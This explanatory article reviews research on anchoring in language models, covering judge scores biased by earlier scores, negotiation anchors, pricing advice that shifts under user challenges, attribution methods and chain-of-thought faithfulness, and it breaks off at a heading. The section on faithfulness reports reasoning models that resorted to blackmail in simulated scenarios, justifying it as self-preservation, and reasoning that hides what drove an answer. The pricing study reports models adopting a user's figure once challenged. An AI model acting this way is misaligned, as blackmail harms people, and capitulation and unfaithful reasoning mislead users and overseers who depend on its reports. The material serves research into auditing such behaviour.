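Developers often have one language model score texts that another has written. If a text scores too low, its writer revises it and the judge scores the new version, sometimes with the earlier score still in the prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether that score affects the new one. They had eight models score 20 texts of decent quality from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts never changed, but the prompt came in three versions:

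- It contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide.
- It also mentioned that the text was a revision.
- It mentioned the revision and added an attempt number from 1 to 4 and an earlier score, drawn at random from below the pass mark.

Each model scored each text 100 times per version at each of four temperatures. The table compares results from the version that included an earlier score with results from the version that had no history.

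| Model | Change in average score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
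| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to 0.04 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight models scored the texts significantly lower, though for two of them the difference was barely significant. The confidence intervals come from resampling the 20 texts, not the 185,271 usable scores. The average effect was close to zero for code reviews and about −0.3 for summaries, creative writing and factual answers.

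The middle version of the prompt makes it possible to split the effect. If $m_0$, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the average scores with no history, with the word "revision" only, and with the full history, then

$$m_2 - m_0 = (m_1 - m_0) + (m_2 - m_1)$$

Calling one creative-writing text a revision lowered GPT-4.1's average score for it from 5.00 to 4.80, and adding the rest of the history lowered it to 4.36. The researchers chose this text because the effect was large.

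Kapetanovic and colleagues warn against attributing the 0.44 to the earlier score. The full history also adds an attempt number and changes the layout, and a judge might mark down a fourth attempt whatever its earlier score. They say that separating these effects would require a matched prompt with an irrelevant number. For example, the prompt could include a file number of 2.1 in place of an earlier score of 2.1.

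Some of their other data come closer to isolating the number. For one summary, they fixed the attempt number at 2 and gave GPT-4.1 earlier scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. Each extra point in the earlier score raised the new score by 0.27, which is an anchoring index of 0.27. Nothing else in the prompt varied, so the number must have caused that slope. When they told the model to disregard the history, the slope fell to about zero, but the scores were still 0.46 lower than without any history. Either all failing scores have the same effect, or something other than the score causes the drop. Testing a passing earlier score, such as 4.8, would help distinguish these explanations, because if the drop persisted, a failing score could not be the cause.

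The researchers found no such slope for the creative-writing text. The model's score began with a 4 almost every time, whatever the earlier score. But the average was 4.36, so the model was giving decimals, and a change between 4.0 and 4.9 wouldn't affect the first digit.

The judges had no information indicating that the earlier scores were random, so relying on them a little may have been reasonable. But the experiment shows that the judges' scores depended on the history, while most users of such judges assume they don't.

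### A history of verdicts

Earlier judgments can affect later ones even if they contain no numbers. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had 12 models answer yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals, such as whether a piece of code was ready for production. The models saw each item alone or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers, with "no" making up 90%, 50% or 10% of the answers. Each version ran ten times. In 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history, the most common verdict differed from the one without history. The average effect was small, at 0.17 standard deviations, but rose to 0.36 for items on which the model was already unsure.

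Temkit's figures cast doubt on its conclusion that models conform, with a mostly-no history pushing them toward "no". The paper defines its bias score after such a history as the change in the share of "no" answers, and reports an average of −0.113. By that definition, "no" became less common. The share of "no" also fell by 0.101 after balanced histories, and the share of "yes" rose by 0.053 after mostly-yes ones. Unless the calculation differed from the published formula, every kind of history made the models more lenient. In the two small models whose token probabilities Temkit checked, mostly-no and mostly-yes histories both raised the probability that the answer began with "Yes".

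A contrast effect could explain some of this. The "no" answers in the histories were correct, so a history with mostly "no" answers about code contained mostly bad code, and a mediocre program may look good after ten terrible ones. Changing only the recorded verdicts, while keeping the same items, would separate the effect of the verdicts from the effect of the items.

Other results don't depend on the sign. Histories of 5 and 50 turns had about the same effect. In the two small models, it also made little difference whether five skewed turns came at the start of a 50-turn conversation, at the end or spread throughout. Temkit then replaced balanced histories of 50 code evaluations with 50 factual questions, such as the capital of France. The shift shrank from 0.30 to 0.05 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 0.45 to 0.18 for Llama 3.2 3B. Most of the effect therefore came from the earlier evaluations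 rather than the length of the conversation.

### A changed answer or a changed rating

A number or claim in a conversation can change a model's answer and then also change how a judge rates that answer. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) separated these effects in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*. A model answered a question, saw the views of six simulated people, and answered again. Judges then rated the second answer from 1 to 5, once without seeing those views and once after seeing them.

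Suppose the first answer gets a 5, and the second gets a 2 from a judge who can't see the other views and a 3 from a judge who can. The rating fell by 2 overall because the change in the answer lowered it by 3 and showing the views to the judge raised it by 1.

The answers did change. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a classifier estimated how strongly each answer supported a particular wrong claim. Average support was 14.2% when the model simply answered again, 9.0% after six correct views and 32.6% after six wrong ones.

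The ratings also changed, but in different directions for different judges, so averaging the judges would hide much of the change. Guerra and colleagues estimated a coefficient $\gamma$ for each judge, which is positive if correct views raise the judge's ratings and wrong views lower them. It was 0.64 for Mistral-7B, so six correct views multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about $e^{0.64}$, or 1.9, and six wrong ones divided them by the same factor. Four judges reacted the opposite way, with coefficients of −0.33 for Gemma-2-9B, −0.24 for Llama-3.1-8B, −0.17 for GPT-5.4-mini and −0.10 for GPT-4o.

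For Qwen2.5-7B, $\gamma$ was −0.01, but the views may still have affected its ratings. The statistical model assumes that correct and wrong views have equal and opposite effects and that an even mix has none. A judge that lowered every rating whenever it saw other views could therefore have a coefficient near zero. The coefficient also doesn't show whether a judge sides with the majority, because the statistical model doesn't include whether the rated answer matches the majority view.

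The experiment also gives a rough measure of how much the speaker matters. Attributing the same claim to named people, instead of repeating it six times without names, lowered the ratings of the revised answers by 0.07 to 0.15 points. The judges couldn't see the views, so the answers themselves must have differed. Giving one person a title such as "team leader" lowered the ratings by another 0.03 to 0.04 points. Repeating the claim six times instead of once made almost no difference.

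### An opening price in a negotiation

In a negotiation, one side also chooses its number for a purpose that the other side may recognise. Takenami and colleagues had pairs of models bargain over 161 items from online classified ads for up to 20 turns. In one condition, they told the seller to open above its target price but didn't specify a figure. In another, they also told the buyer about this tactic.

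The score for each deal was the buyer's utility, which falls by 1 when the price rises by 70% of the gap between the two sides' target prices. The seller's tactic lowered the buyer's utility by 0.38 for GPT-4o and by 0.63 for Llama 3, with GPT-4 and Qwen2.5 in between. Prices therefore rose by about 27% to 44% of the gap. Warning the buyer reduced the increase to roughly 15–31% of the gap.

These figures measure the effect of an instruction, which may change more than the opening price. In one example, two GPT-4o models negotiated over an apartment. Without the instruction, the seller opened at $2,550 and they settled on $2,150. With it, the seller opened at $2,750 and they settled on $2,450. The opening price rose by $200 and the final price by $300, a ratio of 1.5. A buyer who was only drawn toward the opening price should not move further than that price did. The instruction may also have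 made the seller concede less in later turns, but two single conversations could differ this much by chance.

To isolate the effect of the opening price, an auditor could write the seller's first message, change only the price in it, and compare the buyer's first counter-offers. Later offers respond to one another, so the final price reflects the later bargaining as well as the buyer's initial reaction.

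The evidence that reasoning helps is mixed too. Without a warning, the reasoning model o1 lost about as much utility as GPT-4o (0.40 versus 0.38), while QwQ lost less than Qwen2.5, the model it was built on (0.26 versus 0.41). Both reasoning models did clearly better when warned. The conflict with Kraishan's finding that more reasoning did not reduce anchoring is therefore smaller than it first appears.

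### A user's price, before and after the answer

In July 2026, the consultancy CRA published *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, by Maxime Cohen and Eddy Hage-Youssef. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini to price a premium T-shirt using a detailed brief. Without a suggested price, the models' median prices were $65 and $58, respectively. They then added a suggested price from an intern, a manager, McKinsey or one of four other sources.

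The user suggested a price either in the original request or after the model had given one. In the second case, the user first asked, "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?" The table shows how often the models adopted the suggested price exactly.

| Suggested price (Claude / GPT) | Claude, before answering | Claude, after one challenge | GPT, before answering | GPT, after one challenge |
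|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 / $10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $30 / $26 | 3% | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| $52 / $47 | 23% | 100% | 5% | 26% |
| $78 / $70 | 15% | 98% | 7% | 32% |
| $100 / $90 | 0% | 64% | 1% | 1% |
| $160 / $160 | 0% | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| $1,000 / $1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the suggestion came before the answer, Claude's average price fell by $5.38 for a suggestion of $52 and rose by $6.41 for one of $78. Calculated from averages instead of medians, the anchoring index is (6.41 + 5.38)/(78 − 52), or 0.45. After a challenge, Claude nearly always adopted the suggested figure, so the index was close to 1. The source also made little difference after a challenge, when at least 99% of the answers matched the figure for every source. Before the answer, McKinsey's $52 lowered Claude's price by about three times as much as an intern's did.

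The paper concludes that both models move more when the suggestion comes as a challenge, but its data often show the opposite for GPT-5.4 Mini. Suggesting $26 in the original request lowered the average price by $8.30, while suggesting it in a challenge lowered it by less than 50 cents. Counting only exact matches hides this because the model often settled near the suggestion. With $70 in the original request, 85% of its prices were within $2 of that figure, whereas only 68% of conversations had ended in exactly $70 even after five challenges. GPT-5.4 Mini seems harder to move once it has named a price. Its first answer may act as a reference point, though the model could also be repeating the same reasoning.

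*Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* also attributes Claude's reversals to the question "Are you sure?", but the experiment can't show this because every challenge also contained a suggested price. The results for extreme prices suggest that the question isn't enough by itself. When the suggestion was $10, Claude's average after the challenge was still about $63.60, almost the same as before. The challenge also differed from the original request in other ways. It introduced the suggestion with "In fact" instead of "Please also note" and left out the instruction to reason carefully.

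Four follow-up messages would separate the effect of a suggested price from the effect of a challenge. After the model names a price, the auditor asks for a final price, adding nothing, only the challenge "Are you sure?", only the suggestion, or both. Suppose the average final prices are $64, $63, $69 and $78, in that order. The challenge alone lowers the price by $1 and the suggestion alone raises it by $5, so together they should raise it by $4 if their effects are independent. They raise it by $14 instead, so the challenge makes the model rely more on the suggestion.

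The study also covers only one product and two models. It tested a third model, Gemini 3 Flash, but dropped it because its answers were unstable and it hardly responded to the suggestions. The results therefore leave out the model that seemed least susceptible.

### Editing a long conversation

An auditor can edit a conversation in several ways, each of which changes something besides the number's influence.

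| Edit | What it tests | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the number but keep the turn | Does the estimate depend on the number's value? | Later replies may no longer fit the number |
| Alter the model's own earlier answer and replay the rest | Does the model rely on a figure it gave before? | The model might never have given that answer |
| Reset the conversation | What does the whole history contribute? | Facts, instructions and the answer format disappear too |
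| Shuffle the turns | Does the order matter? | Phrases such as "the second flat" may refer to something else |
| Add turns between the number and the question | Does the influence fade with distance? | The conversation gets longer and has new content |

Starting a fresh conversation is easy and useful in practice, and Temkit recommends doing so for each item when a wrong verdict would have serious consequences. But a reset can't show which part of the history affected the judgment. Replacing the earlier turns with neutral ones of similar length, as in Temkit's factual questions, at least separates the effect of the history's content from the effect of its length.

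*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) uses another comparison for a model's own answers, between a self-anchoring condition and independent repetition of the question over five turns. It measures calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. By the fifth turn, GPT-5.2's error had nearly doubled to 0.63 in the self-anchoring condition, while it generally fell with independent repetition. This suggests that the model's earlier answers affect its calibration, but changing one stated confidence level and replaying the conversation would test more directly whether the number itself has an effect.

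Shuffling needs a random order, as another of Temkit's experiments shows. Three models judged 21 items in one conversation, with the good items first and the bad ones last. The share of "no" answers rose from 7% to 100%, which Temkit attributes to the growing history. But the items also got worse, so the share would have risen even if the models had judged each item separately. The overall bias score in this test was not significant. Using several random orders would separate the effect of the history from the effect of item quality, as it would for the conference reviews.

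### Changing only the earlier estimate

In the flat example, the number from an earlier turn is $P$, the model's estimate for another flat. With the listing price at 400 and the user's guess at 380, replaying the conversation with $P$ at 200 and then at 400 gives valuations of 332 and 352, which recovers the weight of 0.10. Shuffling the turns or resetting the conversation doesn't recover it. Shuffling changes nothing because the rule ignores order. Resetting removes $P$, so the result depends on what the model uses in its place, as with a deleted guess.

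To test the effect of distance, the auditor should vary $P$ at every distance instead of comparing single valuations. Suppose ten extra turns about the neighbourhood lower every valuation by 5. Changing $P$ from 200 to 400 still raises the valuation by 20, now from 327 to 347, so the weight on $P$ hasn't changed. Comparing only the valuations at $P = 300$, which fall from 342 to 337, would wrongly suggest that $P$ had lost influence.

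The main problem with replaying a conversation with an altered answer is that the model might never have given that answer. If the other flat's description supports a price of about 300, an earlier answer of 600 looks like a mistake. The model may correct it, ignore it or treat it as evidence that prices in this city are unusually high. In any of these cases, the weight the model gives to 600 would be a poor guide to the weight it gives to an ordinary answer.

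One alternative is to change the other flat's description, perhaps by describing a larger flat, until the model answers 400. The model has then produced the history itself, but the description has changed along with the number, and the valuation may depend on either.

Another option is to run the earlier turn many times, leave the answers unedited, and let each conversation continue. The model's own answers will vary by chance, so some conversations will contain 290 and others 310. If the model explains its answers, the auditor also has to keep the explanation the same, because a run that ends in 290 may mention a noisy street, which could also affect the next valuation.

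This method needs far more data. If the earlier estimates have a standard deviation of 10 and the final valuations scatter by 15, estimating the weight with a standard error of 0.025 takes about $(15/(10 \times 0.025))^2$ = 3,600 conversations. If the auditor sets $P$ to 200 in half of the conversations and 400 in the rest, 36 are enough. As with the user's guess, a sensible compromise is to edit $P$ within a realistic range first, then try wider changes to see whether the weight stays the same. Editing $P$ within a range of 280 to 320, for example, takes about 900 conversations.

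## Dividing the credit among several numbers

Editing one number shows its effect only while every other number stays in the prompt, which can mislead an auditor when numbers interact. Suppose the listing price appears both in an advert and in the user's message. Deleting either mention leaves the valuation unchanged because the model can still read the other, so an auditor who tests each mention separately could conclude that the listing price doesn't matter. Attribution methods avoid this by testing many combinations of present and absent numbers and crediting each number with its average contribution.

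### Four prompts for two numbers

In the flat example, the earlier estimate $P$ stays at 300, while the listing price of 400 and the guess of 380 can each be present or absent. As before, the rule replaces a missing guess with the listing price. Suppose it also replaces a missing listing price with 300.

| Numbers in the prompt | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 300 |
| Listing price only | 350 |
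| Guess only | 332 |
| Both | 342 |

Adding the guess raises the estimate by 32 when the listing price is absent but lowers it by 8 when it is present, an average contribution of +12. Adding the listing price raises the estimate by 50 without the guess and by 10 with it, an average of +30. The two averages add up to 42, the full difference between 300 and 342. Deleting one number at a time from the complete prompt would give contributions of −8 and +10, which add up to only 2.

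The average of +12 describes neither situation, so an auditor should also report the separate contributions. The difference between them, −8 − 32 = −40, measures the interaction. It is negative because the two numbers are partly interchangeable, and the rule uses the listing price when the guess is missing. When both numbers are present and close together, the rule adds their effects, so this interaction exists only because the auditor removes numbers.

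### Banzhaf and Shapley values

Game theorists developed two standard ways of averaging these contributions, originally to measure how much each player adds to a group. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ numbers under study, $S$ any subset that excludes number $i$, and $v(S)$ the estimate when only the numbers in $S$ are present. The Banzhaf value is the plain average of the changes that number $i$ makes to all these subsets:

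$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right]$$

The Shapley value is a weighted average of the same changes:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{\Delta_i(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}},\qquad \Delta_i(S)=v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of elements in $S$, and $\binom{n-1}{|S|}$ is the number of subsets of that size that exclude number $i$. The weights come from adding the numbers to an empty prompt one by one, in every possible order, and averaging the change that number $i$ makes when it is added. With three numbers, the weights are 1/3 when neither of the other two is present, 1/6 for each case where one is present, and 1/3 when both are. The Banzhaf value gives each of these four cases a weight of 1/4.

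The two methods always agree for two numbers, but can differ for three or more. Suppose a model raises a valuation by 24 only if the prompt contains all three of a particular set of numbers. Each number has a Shapley value of 24/3 = 8 and a Banzhaf value of 24/4 = 6. The Shapley values add up to the full 24, but the Banzhaf values add up to only 18. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) notes that Banzhaf values generally don't add up to the total effect, but that the two methods often rank features similarly in practice.

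The weighting matters more with a dozen numbers. The full prompt, which contains all eleven other numbers, has a weight of 1/12 in a Shapley value but only 1/2,048 in a Banzhaf value. About 77% of the Banzhaf weight falls on prompts with four to seven of the others. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) warns that a feature may help in small contexts and do harm in large ones, so a method that concentrates on either small or large contexts can miss one of these effects. The user's guess follows this pattern, adding 32 by itself and subtracting 8 in the full prompt.

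### Removing a number and changing it

An auditor can't tell from a credit of +12 what would happen if the guess were higher. In the complete prompt, deleting the guess replaces 380 with the listing price of 400, which raises the estimate by 8. Raising the guess from 380 to 400 has the same effect. A number can therefore make a negative contribution even though the estimate rises whenever the number does.

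A credit of zero can be equally misleading. If the user guesses 350, adding the guess raises the estimate by 20 when the listing price is absent and lowers it by 20 when the listing price is present, so the guess gets zero credit. Yet every extra thousand euros in the guess still adds 400 euros to the valuation. For guesses between 300 and 400, the credit is $0.40(U-350)$, because 350 is the average of the two values that the rule uses in place of a missing guess. The credit depends heavily on those values. If the rule used 350 instead of 300 for a missing listing price, the credit for a guess of 380 would fall from 12 to 2, even though the model would treat the complete prompt the same way.

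Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this is a general problem for methods with two properties. The credits add up to the total change, and when a model simply adds its inputs' separate effects, each input's credit depends only on its own effect. Shapley values have both properties. For sufficiently flexible models, including ordinary neural networks, these credits can be no better than random guessing at showing whether the output rises or falls as an input increases. The theorem doesn't cover Banzhaf values, which need not add up to the total change, but in the two-number example they are identical to Shapley values and mislead in the same way. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model many times. For an auditor who wants to know how a higher guess would change the output,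 that means measuring a response curve.

Attribution can also explain a change if "absent" means "at its old value". *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) uses Shapley values in this way to explain why a bank's new forecast differs from its previous one. Suppose the listing price rises from 400 to 500 and the guess from 380 to 480, which moves the valuation from 342 to 392. Changing only the listing price would add 58, and changing only the guess would add 40, so the separate effects add up to 98, almost twice the actual change of 50. If the listing price changes first, it contributes 58 and the guess contributes −8, while if the guess changes first, it contributes 40 and the listing price contributes 10. Averaging over both orders credits the listing price with 34 and the guess with 16, which add up to the actual change.

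### Three inflation figures

*Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (Anesti, Hill and Joseph, 2025) applied Shapley values directly to a model's numerical answers. GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, answered a Bank of England survey in the role of 3,808 different respondents. The prompt gave recent inflation rates of 17% for food (9.8% in restaurants and cafes), 88% for energy and 5% for everything else. The model chose a range for how much prices had risen over the past year. To calculate the Shapley values, the researchers set absent rates to zero instead of deleting them, and treated food and restaurants as one item. The table shows the contributions in percentage points.

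| Inflation rate | Changing only this rate | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Food and restaurants | 7.04 | 6.18 |
| Energy | 1.74 | 2.79 |
| Everything else | 2.10 | 1.76 |

Energy inflation has the smallest effect when only one rate changes, but the second-largest Shapley value. Anesti and colleagues attribute the difference to interactions, especially between high food and high energy inflation. But part of it may come from the different baselines. When only one rate changes, the others stay at their long-run averages, while the Shapley calculation sets absent rates to zero.

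The Shapley values should add up to the difference between the average answer with all three rates (11.80%) and the average with all of them at zero (0.07%), which is 11.73 percentage points. The published values add up to 10.73, which suggests a misprint.

To judge whether the model relied on the right figures, the researchers varied each rate and compared the effect on the answer with that item's share of the price index. Over the range where the answers rose steadily, each extra point of food and restaurant inflation raised the answer by 0.68 points, four times the 0.17 points that its 17% share of the index would justify. The Shapley values alone could not have shown this, because the comparison requires changing the rates.

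### Credit for the anchor in the wheel question

Valencia-Clavijo used attribution to test whether an anchor's influence shows up in a model's probabilities. The study covered the original wheel question and ten variants, on topics such as the share of Asian countries in the United Nations, and the anchors were always 55 points apart. The six models, all small and old, range from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B. Across all models and variants, the higher anchor raised the expected answer by a median of about 12.3 points, or an anchoring index of about 0.22.

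To attribute credit, the study divides the prompt into four fields: a scene ("The roulette wheel landed on"), the comparative question, the request for an estimate, and the anchor, which appears twice, after the scene and after the comparison. It again computes the log-probabilities of the 101 answers, this time for each of the 16 combinations of present and absent fields. The anchor's credit for an answer is the change in that answer's log-probability when the anchor is added, averaged over the combinations of the other three fields. The first version of the paper calls these credits Shapley values, but its formula is an unweighted average, so they are Banzhaf values. The study then averages the credits over all 101 answers and compares the result for the high and the low anchor.

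The two kinds of evidence often conflicted. For GPT-Neo-125M, the high anchor raised the expected answer in all ten variants, by 4 to 11 points, but it received less credit on average than the low anchor in eight of them. Valencia-Clavijo treats these negative differences in credit as evidence against anchoring and subtracts them in an overall score, which is below zero for this model.

The average over answers explains how this can happen. Without an anchor, the high and low prompts are identical, so those terms cancel when the study compares the credits. What remains is the average difference in log-probability between the two anchors, and that average doesn't depend on which answers are high and which are low. Suppose there are only two candidate answers, 20% and 80%, and the model gives the rest of its probability to other text:

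| | Low anchor | High anchor, example A | High anchor, example B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "20%" | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Probability of "80%" | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Expected answer after rescaling | 50 | 68 | 65 |
| Average change in log-probability | | 0 | −0.14 |

In example A, the high anchor doubles the probability of the answer 80% and halves that of the answer 20%. The log-probabilities change by +0.69 and −0.69, so their average is zero even though the expected answer rises by 18 points. In example B, the expected answer rises by 15 points but the attribution is negative, as it usually was for GPT-Neo. The average also weights an answer with a probability of one in a million as heavily as the most likely one.

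The significance test for the behavioural shift has the same flaw, because it checks whether the average difference across the 101 log-probabilities is zero. One pair of anchors moved Llama-2-7B's expected answer by 53 points, which was not significant, while a 1.5-point shift in Phi-2 was highly significant.

The disagreement can also come from the incomplete prompts. The expected answer uses only the complete prompt, but the anchor's credit is an average over eight combinations of the other fields. Seven of these lack at least one field, and four lack the request for an estimate.

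A better measure would credit the anchor for changes in the expected answer. In the two-answer table, the credits would be +18 and +15. When the other fields are present, these agree in sign with the behaviour by construction. The attribution would then show how the anchor's effect depends on the scene or the comparative question.

### Broken sentences, the choice of parts and cost

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 26 explanation methods as combinations of three choices: how to remove an input, which output to analyse, and how to summarise the influence. The first choice is especially difficult with text. Valencia-Clavijo's procedure replaces a removed field with an empty string, so a prompt may stop after "The roulette wheel landed on". If only the anchor of 65 remains, the entire prompt is "65." followed by "65?". The model's response to such fragments may have little to do with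 how it treats a normal question. Replacing a figure with a neutral value keeps the sentence intact but adds new information. An inflation rate of zero, for example, would mean that prices have stopped rising.

The auditor also has to decide what counts as one part. Suppose three figures add 24 to a valuation, but only when all three are in the prompt. Each then has a Shapley value of 8. If the auditor groups two of them, the group and the third figure get 12 each, so the third figure's credit rises by half although the model hasn't changed. The grouping should depend on what the auditor wants to find out. To test whether the user's remark matters, the auditor can treat the whole remark as one part. To isolate the effect of the figure in it, the auditor should keep the surrounding words in every prompt.

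Every additional part doubles the number of combinations. Four parts need 16 prompts, a dozen need 4,096, and twenty need more than a million. Auditors can run fewer prompts by grouping parts or testing a random sample of combinations. Deleting one part at a time takes only 13 prompts for a dozen parts. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses attribution to select useful passages for a model, found this shortcut reasonable on a small budget but less accurate than Shapley values.

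Many commercial models don't provide the log-probabilities needed to score fixed answers, so the auditor has to average sampled answers instead. For Banzhaf values, every sampled answer helps estimate every number's credit, as in a regression on a balanced set of prompts. If answers to each prompt have a standard deviation of 15, estimating each number's credit with a standard error of 1 takes 900 answers in total, whether the auditor divides them equally among 4 prompts or 60.

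Randomness can also undermine the properties that make Shapley values attractive, as Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) show in *llmSHAP*. If the auditor draws one answer per combination and reuses it throughout, the credits add up exactly to the difference between two answers, but both answers are noisy. If the auditor draws fresh answers for each comparison, the credits may not add up.

For forecasts, the auditor must also choose a scale. *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (2026) builds a probability estimate from the Shapley values of separate factors, which is easier in log-odds because sums can't produce a probability above 100%. If each of two factors adds 1.1 to the log-odds of an even chance, either one raises the probability to 75%, and both raise it to 90%. In percentage points, the first factor adds 25 and the second only 15, so the factors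 appear to interact even though they don't in log-odds.

### Hundreds of passages

A long document can contain too many numbers for an auditor to test every combination. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that handles about 1,000 parts, compared with about 20 for earlier methods that measure interactions. The method hides carefully chosen sets of parts, records how the output changes, and uses techniques from error-correcting codes to work out which combinations were responsible. It assumes that only a few combinations matter and can fail if many do. It still takes thousands of model calls, though a follow-up, *ProxySPEX* (2025), needs fewer.

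One of the tests used questions that require adding, counting or sorting figures in a paragraph. On long inputs, SPEX, Kang and colleagues' algorithm, predicted the effect of hiding random parts better than methods that score each word separately. But the scores in this test were based on the probability of the model's original answer. Suppose that answer is 342. If removing one figure changes it to 350 and removing another changes it to 50, both removals can make "342" equally unlikely. The scores would then show that both figures support the answer, but not how far or in which direction each one moves it. SPEX accepts any numerical output, so an auditor could use the model's estimate instead of that probability.

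Searching for the most influential passages takes less computation than measuring every interaction. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses a guided search to trace an output to the passages in a long context that contributed most to it. For a valuation based on a long file, this could narrow hundreds of passages to a few, and the auditor could then change the numbers in those passages one at a time.

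A search based on removal can miss numbers the model learned in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested four attribution methods on three open models before and after training the models on some of the material in the prompts. The rankings of passages changed considerably, with agreement between 0.34 and 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the three methods that measure changes in the answer's probability, scores tended to fall after the training. The methods also couldn't reliably identify passages containing material from the training, and the best was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

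Trinh and colleagues regard the lower scores as a failure because the passages still support the answer. But a low score may be correct for an auditor asking whether the passage's presence made a difference. Even then, it doesn't show that the model would ignore a different number in the same place. In the flat example, a listing price of 300 gets no credit because the rule would use 300 anyway, but changing it to 350 would alter the estimate. A thorough auditor therefore also changes figures that match what the model would probably assume without them, even if removing them has no effect.

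Written reasoning can also hide the influence of numbers in the prompt. Suppose a model writes "about 350 seems fair" before answering 350. Removing numbers from the prompt but keeping that sentence could make them all look irrelevant, even if the user's guess led the model to write it. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) addresses this by tracing influence from the prompt through the generated text to the answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) assigns credit to individual sentences in the reasoning. Regenerating the reasoning for every combination of numbers captures their total effect but doesn't show how much of it passed through the reasoning.

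## Whether the stated reasoning names the number that mattered

Many models write out their reasoning before they give an estimate, and the simplest way to look for reference points is to read this text, called the chain of thought. Researchers call it faithful to the extent that it matches the process that produced the answer. That process is hard to observe, so they usually look for inconsistent behaviour, as *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains. For example, a hint in the prompt may change the answer while the reasoning presents the new answer as the result of ordinary analysis.

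### Mentioned, credited and used

A number can appear in a model's reasoning, be described in its output as an influence, or affect its estimate, and any of these can happen without the other two. Suppose the model in the flat example writes a short explanation before each valuation. When the listing price is 400, the rule uses a guess of 380 but not a guess of 600.

| The model writes | Change to the guess | Estimate | The guess is |
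|---|---|---|---|
| "The user guesses 600. The flat is in good condition." | 600 to 650 | stays at 350 | only mentioned |
| "I gave the user's opinion some weight." | 600 to 650 | stays at 350 | only credited |
| "The flat is in good condition." | 380 to 430 | rises from 342 to 362 | only used |

In the last row, the guess is a hidden reference point.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether stated reasons affected the decisions of four reasoning models that resorted to blackmail in simulated scenarios. The models gave justifications such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". The researchers had the model rewrite its reasoning from such a sentence on, and repeated this until no similar sentence appeared. Removing the justifications this way barely changed the final decisions. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail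 had a larger effect.

An auditor could treat a sentence like "I'll start from the user's 380" the same way. But the 380 stays in the prompt, so the result shows only whether the sentence mattered. The blackmail result has the same limit, because a tendency toward self-preservation might influence a model that never writes about it.

### Direct and indirect effects

A number can affect an estimate by changing the reasoning, or it can bypass the reasoning and affect the answer directly. To separate the two routes, the auditor combines each version of the prompt with each version of the text. Suppose the flat model writes one explanation when the user guesses 380 and another when the user guesses 430:

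| | Text written for 380 | Text written for 430 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess of 380 in the prompt | 342 | 348 |
| Guess of 430 in the prompt | 356 | 362 |

If $E(u, c)$ is the estimate with guess $u$ and text $c$, the effects are

$$\text{total} = E(430, c_{430}) - E(380, c_{380}) = 362 - 342 = 20$$

$$\text{direct} = E(430, c_{380}) - E(380, c_{380}) = 356 - 342 = 14$$

$$\text{indirect} = E(380, c_{430}) - E(380, c_{380}) = 348 - 342 = 6$$

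Raising the guess by 50 therefore adds 14 directly and 6 through the text. The guess's weight of 0.40 splits into 0.28 and 0.12.

The parts don't always add up to the total. If the top-right estimate were 345, the indirect effect would be 3, and the parts would add up to 14 + 3 = 17 instead of 20. The missing 3 would be an interaction, meaning that the new text has more influence when the prompt contains the matching guess. A real model writes a different text each time, so the auditor also has to average over many texts.

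Holding the text fixed can make it contradict the prompt, as can happen in edited conversations. If the user's guess is 380 in the old text but 430 in the new prompt, the model may react to the contradiction. Macar and colleagues found that sentences they wrote or copied from elsewhere changed models' decisions much less than alternatives the model generated in context. A transplanted text could likewise have less influence than one the model would write itself.

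The split between direct and indirect effects also depends on where the text ends. If the text ends with "so about 342", almost all of the guess's effect will count as indirect, even though a reader would see no sign of the guess in the text. Cutting the text before its first estimate gives a more useful split.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how much models' answers depend on their stated reasoning by inserting mistakes into it or paraphrasing it. The models relied heavily on their reasoning for some tasks and mostly ignored it for others. Larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks.

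### When the reasoning leaves out a hint

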